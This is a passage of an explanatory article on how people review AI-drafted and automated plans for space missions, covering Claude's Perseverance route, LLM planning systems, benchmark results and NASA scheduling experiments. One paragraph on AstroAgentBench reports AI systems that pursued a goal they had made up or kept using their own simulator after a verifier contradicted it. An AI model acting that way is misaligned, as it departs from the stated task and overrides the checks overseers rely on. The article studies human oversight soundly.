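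The drivers' advantage would shrink if the engineers also gave Claude the ground-level photographs. Claude might then avoid the ripples itself, and reviewers would have to contribute something else, such as better judgement about the same pictures. The correction in the corridor doesn't show how well they would do that. The advantage also shrinks with distance, because the rover's cameras show nearby ground much better than ground 200 metres away. Towards the end of a long drive, the drivers may know little more than Claude did, and the next new information about the ground comes from the cameras when the rover gets there.

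AutoNav may not use that information well on sand. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the two maps that the onboard software traditionally keeps, one of the ground's height and one of how hard it is to cross. A height map records shape, so smooth, loose sand can look much like firm ground. The researchers added hazard estimates from a trained model, with measured wheel slip as the ground truth, to a modified version of Perseverance's flight software and tested it on a rover on Earth. The software raises a fault if the rover tries to cross ground whose average hazard is above a set limit.

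*OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, an AI model that handles both images and text. A person describes good driving ground in words, and the model scores every pixel of a single camera image against the description. A path planner treats the scores as speeds and looks for the quickest route. Ku and colleagues tested the system on a physical rover and on simulated Mars and Moon rovers across 200 computer-generated terrains. The system relies on the assumption that ground that looks like loose sand behaves like loose sand. The drivers made much the same judgement about the ripples.

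### "Without the input of human route planners"

JPL announced that the team used AI to create a safe route "without the input of human route planners". This is a fair description of the first draft, if nobody sketched a path for Claude to follow, but not of the routes that Perseverance drove.

On NASA's map of the 10 December drive, short blue lines at the start mark a stretch that the drivers planned themselves, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead.

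| Part of the 10 December drive | Who or what decided it | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| First stretch | Rover drivers | The rover's images of the ground ahead |
| Later waypoints | Claude, subject to the drivers' changes | Orbital images and slope data; the drivers could also use ground-level images |
| Exact path between waypoints | AutoNav, inside the keep-in zones | Images the rover took during the drive |

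The short first stretch may have been routine. Brown reports that on a 175-metre drive in 2021, the rover used the first eight metres to build a terrain map before AutoNav took over. Even so, a driver chose the rover's path at the start of the 10 December drive. Drivers' knowledge had also informed the plan earlier, through the material the engineers gave Claude.

Some news reports credited the AI with more than JPL did. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* calls the drive "fully planned" by AI and says the demonstration worked "without manual input". Astronomy writes that a vision-language model entirely planned and executed the route, but the same article mentions the manual tweaks, and AutoNav steered the rover. Buntz more carefully describes the drives as planned "with the help of" AI-generated waypoints.

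The two successful drives tested Claude's draft together with the drivers' edits, the zones and AutoNav. Saying that people contributed nothing would wrongly make the drives evidence that Claude's routes were safe as drafted. Nobody sent the rover the unedited route, so nobody knows whether it would have got through the corridor that way, perhaps with AutoNav's help.

### A route without reasons

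A list of waypoints is a much simpler plan than the partial-order plans described earlier. The rover must reach the waypoints in sequence, so reviewers of a seven-waypoint route have only one order to consider, whereas seven unordered actions could be carried out in 5,040 different orders.

But the list gives only positions, with no causal links like the one that showed why the invented rover had to photograph its rock before driving away. The fourth waypoint might be there to avoid a boulder field, to line the rover up with the next corridor, or for no particular reason. A driver who wants to move it three metres east has to work out its purpose from the images.

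Claude identified boulder fields and ripples before choosing the path, so it may have produced reasons for its choice. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the drivers saw them. Written reasons would be useful, but a program couldn't check them as it can check causal links, because somebody has to look at the ground to check a claim like "this segment avoids soft ground".

*Space-LLaVA* (2024) includes an example of what such reasons might look like, though with the roles reversed, as a vision-language model reviews a four-leg path proposed by a ground team. The model identifies shadows on the first two legs that could hide obstacles, and uneven ground close to the third. It then suggests another path, which is about 9 per cent longer by its coordinates. A driver could check each of these concerns against the picture. But the model's list of safety concerns doesn't mention the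 fourth leg, which makes up 40 per cent of the team's path, so a reader can't tell whether the model found that leg safe or overlooked it.

### What remains unpublished

Neither JPL nor Anthropic has published how many changes the drivers made, how serious the errors would have been if left uncorrected, or how long the review took. They have not compared Claude's routes with routes that drivers planned independently over the same ground. It is unclear how many drafts Claude produced before the team had two it was willing to send. Anthropic, which described the changes as minor, has an interest in how well its model did.

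Two successful drives are too few to show that the failure rate is low. Even if one in five drives failed after all the checks on their routes, the chance of two successes in a row would be 64 per cent.

Anthropic reports that engineers estimate Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route, but JPL's announcement doesn't include this estimate. The total time saved depends on whether the estimate covers the review. Suppose a driver takes 60 minutes to draw a route and a colleague takes 20 minutes to check it. If Claude cuts the drawing to 30 minutes, but the check now takes 40 because nobody in the room drew the route, the team saves 10 minutes instead of 30.

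Spirit and Opportunity's tactical planners preferred to build their plans piece by piece, partly because it helped them understand the result. Drivers who receive a finished route lose that way of understanding it, and they may also be too ready to accept a route that looks competent. But a driver who has spent an hour drawing a route may be a poor judge of its faults. A trial could measure these effects by having drivers check both routes they drew and routes they were given, with known errors in each.

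NASA does not appear to have announced another AI-planned drive since December 2025, and no technical paper on the two drives seems to have been published. In August 2026, when Perseverance had driven more than a marathon's distance, Brown still described the December drives as two demonstrations, and people were still choosing the rover's destinations.

### Other language models in mission planning

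*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) contrasts projects in which a language model controls a spacecraft with its own approach, in which a model runs experiments on Earth to develop control software and never commands the vehicle. Claude's role in December was between the two. It finished its work before the rover moved, but the commands it wrote were sent to Mars after engineers had checked and edited them.

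Some systems restrict what the model can decide. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) deals with spacecraft rendezvous, in which one craft approaches another. A language model turns an operator's request into a partly completed specification, and other planning modules fill in the rest. If the operator names a region for a waypoint, the system accepts only a waypoint inside it. If the operator gives some of the coordinates, the system keeps those and works out the others. Like a keep-in zone, this lets a person set a firm limit without drawing the whole path.

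*Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) also starts from a command in ordinary language. Its software, SAGES, converts the command into a numerical form and generates a trajectory that satisfies the safety constraints. A monitor runs alongside but uses the same numerical form, so it might not detect that the conversion misrepresented what the operator wanted.

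*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence by testing five AI systems on 35 space planning problems, such as scheduling satellite observations and designing relay networks. Each system had two hours per problem and could write and run its own code. A separate program then recalculated each plan's geometry, timing and resource use to check whether it was valid. The program scored valid plans on usefulness and gave invalid ones zero.

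| Model | Valid plans out of 35 | Average score, relay networks | Average score, stereo imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 64.91 | 68.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35 | 57.77 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 35.67 | 13.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 12.25 | 19.16 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Best conventional solvers | Not applicable | 61.79 | 96.05 |

Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI systems can do now. The difference between valid and useful plans is more relevant to plan review. Every plan from the Kimi system was valid, so a reviewer who checked only for broken rules would have approved them all, but its stereo imaging plans were nearly worthless. Stereo imaging needs overlapping pictures of the same place from suitable angles, and the system often scheduled pictures that were allowed but could not be combined into stereo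 products.

The Claude system sometimes misread a stereo problem and optimised for a goal it had made up. The MiniMax system sometimes continued to use a simulator it had written after the verifier's results contradicted it. The more successful systems corrected their own code to match the verifier's results. Wang and colleagues trace some of the stereo failures to instructions that were ambiguous about which sideways direction was positive. An engineer could have clarified this in one sentence, but the test rules allowed no human help.

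## Experiments on how well people check automated plans

Mission records contain little evidence of how many errors reviewers catch, because an error caught before uplink leaves few traces. In experiments, researchers can give many people the same problem and count their mistakes. Jessica Marquez and her colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center have done this several times with astronauts' timelines. Their participants built schedules rather than reviewing ones generated by a program, so the results are better evidence of which constraints people struggle with than of how well people find mistakes in a finished plan.

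Professional planners on Earth spend weeks preparing schedules for the crew of the International Space Station. On a mission to Mars, consulting them about every change would be slow because of the signal delay, so NASA wants to know how much of the scheduling the astronauts could do themselves.

### Which constraints people find difficult

Karasinski, Bresina and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Characterization of Scheduling Task Complexity*, tested 31 people with Playbook, a scheduling program that shows each crew member's day as a row of blocks. Users can drag the blocks, and Playbook outlines a block in red if it breaks a constraint.

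One group of participants filled the gaps in a partly empty timeline, while the other fit new high-priority activities into a full one. Each person solved a baseline problem without constraints and then eight with a single type of constraint on either a third or two-thirds of the activities. The timeline never had room for every activity, so participants worked in order of priority.

Karasinski and colleagues ranked the nine conditions by difficulty, using a score that combined time taken, violations made along the way, participants' workload ratings, and the quality of the finished plan. They also wrote a program that solved the same problems by making random choices, and ran it 10,000 times for each condition to see whether its results would predict what people found hard.

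These are the ranks when two-thirds of the activities had constraints, with 1 the hardest of the nine conditions:

| Constraint | Example | People, scheduling | People, rescheduling | Program, rescheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time window | Start after 9:00 and end by 10:30 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Shared equipment | Two people can't use one treadmill at once | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordering | A must come before B | 3 | 6 | 1 |
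| Required resource | Only while communications are available | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The program predicted the difficulty of scheduling fairly well but did poorly on rescheduling, where its predictions were worst for ordering constraints. Karasinski and colleagues suggest that people moved the two linked activities one after the other, while the program chose activities at random, regardless of the link.

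They also estimated the number of ways to solve each problem by multiplying the number of options at each step. This estimate did not correlate with any measure of human performance. Rescheduling with many time windows had a median of about 90,000 possible sequences of choices, the fewest of any condition, but people found it the second hardest of the rescheduling problems. Rescheduling with a few resource requirements had about 10 billion and was the second easiest.

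*Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez and Karasinski, 2022) reports that participants took much longer to deal with time windows, but shared equipment led to more violations. This is probably because users concentrate on the row with the activity they are moving, while an equipment clash can involve another crew member's row. Similarly, the procedure change that led to the temporary loss of SOHO looked harmless on its own but caused problems in safe mode.

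In *Human Performance of Novice Schedulers for Complex Spaceflight Operations Timelines*, Marquez, Edwards and colleagues (2021) found that more constraints generally made the problems harder for 15 novices, though a small number of constraints seemed manageable. Karasinski and colleagues cite that paper for a full discussion of their own experiment, so the two papers should not count as separate confirmations. An earlier pilot study by Lee, Marquez and Edwards (2021), also titled *Crew autonomy through self-scheduling*, suggested the same with nine non-expert planners.

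In 226 of the 248 trials with constraints, the novices scheduled every high-priority and medium-priority activity. But Playbook contained every constraint and outlined each violation in red, and a plan reviewer may not have that help. If somebody had forgotten to enter "stow the arm before driving", Playbook would not have marked plans that violated it. The relative ease of the ordering problems is therefore little evidence that reviewers would notice a missing ordering constraint. Real plans also mix several types of constraint, and Karasinski and colleagues say it is unclear how the types would interact.

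### Scheduling aids in a simulated mission

Marquez's group next tested Playbook in HERA, an isolated mock spacecraft at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Crews of four spend 45 days there on a simulated mission to Phobos, a moon of Mars. Each crew member had to schedule dozens of activities for the whole crew over one full day. On half the missions, Playbook greyed out the "No-Go" zones where an activity would break a constraint, and suggested ways to repair violations.

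*Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6* (Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez, 2025) compared eight people who had these aids with eight who did not. Those with the aids finished 20 per cent faster and committed 33 per cent fewer violations, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Preliminary figures from the same campaign show smaller differences. Marquez, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Crew Autonomy Through Self-Scheduling*, give these medians:

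| Measure | Without aids | With aids | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations created | 71 | 58 | 18% fewer |
| Time taken | 47.8 min | 43.7 min | 8% less |
| Workload rating | 43 | 45 | Slightly higher |

The later figures may be averages, which one or two unusual people can shift a lot in a group of eight. The aids probably help, since avoiding a grey area is easier than working out where it should be, but sixteen people are too few to establish by how much.

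The counts of 58 and 71 cover violations that people created while moving activities around, which Playbook marked for them to fix. They don't show how many errors were left in the finished schedule, which would matter more to a mission.

Like mission planners, the HERA crews had a time limit, which was 75 minutes per person according to another talk, *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, 2025). Marquez concludes that one person using the aids can make a complex schedule in under an hour, but the median time without the aids was also under an hour.

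Zheng (2023) reports that one astronaut had scheduled activities with Playbook aboard the International Space Station. The trial showed that this was possible, but Playbook's features at the time could not handle the station's complex planning constraints.

Mission teams could do better or worse than these participants. Trained planners know the common mistakes and have simulators, but their plans are more complicated and a mistake can mean losing the spacecraft. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens, in *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (edited by Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan, 2005), advise that an evaluation's results apply best to work with similar subject matter and similarly expert operators. By that standard, the HERA results apply fairly well to astronauts rearranging their own day and much less well to rover engineers approving a drive.

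### When people rely on the program too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a program's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the program did not flag it.

Either could happen with No-Go zones. If two experiments need the same freezer but nobody has entered this in Playbook, the user sees open space on the timeline and could schedule both at once. If somebody has entered a time window incorrectly, Playbook may grey out a usable hour, which the user then leaves empty, and the crew loses the time.

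The HERA comparison counted only violations of constraints in Playbook, so it could not detect this kind of mistake. The aids could reduce violations by a third without making anyone better at noticing a missing constraint.

An aid can even improve the total while making people worse at the part of the job that only they can do. Suppose a batch of plans contains 100 errors, 90 of which break rules that the software checks:

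| Errors caught | Of the 90 the software checks | Of the other 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| People with software | 90 | 2 | 92 |

In this invented example, people alone catch 70 per cent of each kind of error. With the software, they catch everything it flags, but they come to depend on its warnings and look less carefully for other errors. They catch far more errors overall, but miss eight of those outside the software's rules, up from three. The loss of attention may be much smaller in practice, but an experiment that reported only the totals would not show it.

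When Perseverance landed, software checked only a small share of the rover's flight rules, so a plan without warnings still needed a lot of checking. Errors that a rover team's software has no rules for include wrong battery predictions and photographs of the wrong patch of ground. Training might help if it taught people which rules the software does not check.

The aids did change how people felt about Playbook. *Multidimensional Usability Assessment in Spaceflight Analog Missions*, by Shelat, Homer and colleagues, reports ratings from 32 crew members over two HERA campaigns. On a scale from −3 to +3, those with the aids rated Playbook's dependability, meaning how far they felt in control, at 2.34 on average, compared with 1.73 for those without. They also rated its efficiency higher, at 2.28 against 1.78.

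Both differences were statistically significant on their own (p = 0.018 and p = 0.033). But Shelat and colleagues made seven such comparisons, and a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.007. Even if the effect is real, feeling in control is different from catching errors. A user who can see all of Playbook's restrictions may feel well informed about a schedule that violates a restriction missing from Playbook.

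### When people ask for explanations

An explanation might counter automation bias by giving people something to check besides the plan, but only if they read the explanation.

*Key Issues in Interactive Problem Solving* (Cortellessa, Giuliani and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment with an automated scheduling system. Participants could hand a problem over to the program or keep control and solve it interactively. Their choice depended on both their expertise and the difficulty of the problem, and the effect of each varied with the other. What novices delegate may therefore be a poor guide to what expert planners will delegate, and experts may choose differently on easy and hard problems.

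The participants tended to ask for explanations when problem solving had failed. MAPGEN's users similarly wanted to know why an activity would not fit. This is a sensible use of time, but it leaves a gap in plan review because dangerous plans often appear to have worked. The invented rover's faulty plan produced a complete timeline with no warnings, so a reviewer would have had no particular reason to ask for an explanation, even if the software offered one.

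In *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Systems*, Cortellessa and Cesta (2006) describe experiments on the same choices and on whether experts and non-experts made them differently. They point out that researchers had put most of their effort into building prototypes and much less into evaluating them. A year earlier, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens made a related complaint, quoting one evaluation whose goal was to show that "some people can guide search, not that most people can". Such a result shows that working with a program can help, but the people running a mission need to know how reliably it helps those on shift.

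Cortellessa and Cesta also had a practical interest in explanations. Cortellessa describes the interface of MEXAR, a planner for sending the data stored aboard ESA's Mars Express orbiter to Earth. The designers wanted users to trust its algorithms and also to be closely involved in solving the problem. These aims can conflict, since a user who trusts the algorithms has less reason to get involved. The team ran a usability study to find difficulties people had in using the program, not to measure whether they could spot a bad downlink plan.

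Kichkaylo, vanBuskirk and colleagues argue in *Mixed-Initiative Planning for Space Exploration Missions* that explaining a finished plan is a mistake, because by then the plan is too complex to understand and it is too late to address people's concerns. Their system, CMMD, lets users explore the options while the plan is being developed.

In one of their examples, a spacewalk requires an airlock check at most a day beforehand. The plan may already contain a check for another activity. The planner can reuse that check or add a second one. Reusing it saves work but ties the spacewalk's timing to the other activity. CMMD keeps both versions so that the user can compare them. It also records why each activity is in the plan, so removing the spacewalk would not remove a check that another activity still requires.

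A reviewer who saw only the finished timeline would see one airlock check and might not realise that anybody had made a choice. Kichkaylo and colleagues argue for a design here rather than report an experimental result, but their reasoning fits the experience of the tactical planners who preferred to build MAPGEN's plans in pieces. It is less helpful to others at an approval meeting, who must judge a plan they did not build.

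### A test with planted errors

An experiment could test Russell and Norvig's claim that plan refinement makes plans easier for people to verify. Half the reviewers would see an ordinary timeline of the rover's day, and the other half would see the same timeline with the necessary orderings marked and a reason beside each. Some of the plans would be sound, and others would lack a commitment, such as stowing the arm before driving.

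The experimenters would have to count the sound plans that reviewers wrongly rejected as well as the errors they found. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected every plan would get a perfect score. The experimenters would also have to record how long each review took, since a display that helps people find more errors in three hours may be useless to a team with 40 minutes.

Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors with one display and 85 per cent with the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the experimenters would need about 120 attempts to find an error in each group. Sixteen reviewers per group could provide these if each checked plans containing eight errors in total. The experimenters would need more attempts if some reviewers were much better than others, because eight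 attempts by one person would then be less informative than eight by different people.

Planting so many errors probably makes the experiment's detection rates higher than they would be in daily operations. A reviewer who has already found three mistakes will look for a fourth, while an engineer on a real mission may go weeks without seeing a serious one. The comparison between displays might still hold. Mixing a few faulty plans into a long series of sound ones would be more realistic, but it would take far more of the reviewers' time.

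Mission engineers would be the best participants, but they have little time to spare. Bresina and Morris ran into this problem when they wanted to test their explanations on MAPGEN's users. A team could partly get around it by planting errors in rehearsals, such as the two-week rehearsal before Perseverance's Onboard Planner took over, as long as no planted error could reach a real uplink.

### What Mars operators said in interviews

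Chan and colleagues interviewed ten Curiosity and Perseverance staff for about ten hours in total and sorted their remarks into themes. Seven were veterans of Mars missions, and six had worked on both rovers. Unlike the scheduling experiments, this interview study had experienced participants, but the researchers did not give them a plan to check. They also did not measure trust, although the paper's subtitle refers to "operational trust".

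About 40 per cent of the remarks they classified were about "bridge builders", people who help the scientists and engineers understand each other. Other remarks described colleagues who kept everyone up to date or helped the team meet its deadline. The missions created formal roles for some of this work months after operations began, when the need became clear.

Chan and colleagues conclude that operators will trust an autonomous system more if it analyses risks accurately, communicates them clearly and considers the wider mission. This is plausible, but they inferred it from how people described working with one another, in interviews held about two years before the Onboard Planner took control of Perseverance's schedule. More trust is also not always better, because a reviewer who trusts a planner more than its reliability justifies will miss more of its mistakes.

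The interviews are more informative about the setting of review. One operator described the job as anticipating arguments and proposing compromises early, so that everyone felt they were getting something. Another said everyone should end up content with the plan. This is a good way to get a plan that serves many scientists, and those who took part in the discussion are well placed to notice when a plan misses its purpose. But by the time they approve it, they have all heard the same arguments and accepted the same assumptions.

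HERA's crews also tended to collaborate. Marquez, Zheng and colleagues had asked them to schedule individually, but voice recordings showed more discussion than the researchers expected. *Evaluation of Self-Scheduling Exercises Completed by Analog Crewmembers* reports that crews finished the exercises faster and found them easier as a team than individually. Neither result means that a team catches more errors than its members would separately, and there is a statistical reason to be cautious about assuming so.

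### Why extra reviewers may add little

Suppose each reviewer catches 80 per cent of faulty plans. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that two reviewers both miss a faulty plan is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. The chance that three all miss it is 0.8 per cent.

Now suppose that one fault in ten is invisible to all of them, perhaps because it comes from a wrong number in a power model they all use. For each reviewer still to catch 80 per cent overall, he or she must catch eight-ninths of the visible faults. Out of 1,000 faulty plans, the number that get past everyone is then:

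| Reviewers | Independent mistakes | One fault in ten invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 111 |
| 3 | 8 | 101 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | 100 |

A single reviewer performs equally well in both columns, so testing people one at a time would not reveal the difference. In the right-hand column, the second reviewer misses 56 per cent of the faults that the first one missed, compared with 20 per cent in the left-hand column. Adding people after the third reviewer achieves almost nothing.

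A less extreme overlap can also matter. If *q* is each reviewer's chance of missing a fault and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is *q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*). With *q* at 0.2, a correlation of only 0.25 doubles this chance from 4 to 8 per cent.

Reviewers who work separately can still tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose that half the faults are obvious and each reviewer catches 99 per cent of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer catches 61 per cent, for an average of 80 per cent. Two reviewers will then both miss 7.6 per cent of the faults, almost all of them subtle. This is nearly twice the 4 per cent obtained by multiplying their average miss rates.

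People may also check less carefully when they know that somebody else will look. If two reviewers each catch 55 per cent of errors instead of 80 per cent, together they miss 20.25 per cent even when their mistakes are independent, slightly more than the 20 per cent that one careful reviewer would miss.

A team can make its reviewers less likely to make the same mistakes by giving them different information or different jobs. For example, the engineers who corrected Claude's route had ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen. One reviewer could start from the scientists' original request and another from the latest telemetry, and both could write down their concerns before the meeting.

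The team can also use the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a month's plans, another finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. The first reviewer caught 12 of the second's 15, or 80 per cent, so the first reviewer's 20 errors are probably about 80 per cent of the total, which would be 25. Together they found 23, so about two remain. This estimate also depends on the reviewers missing errors independently. The counts exclude errors that neither reviewer could have seen, so the true number remaining could be much higher.
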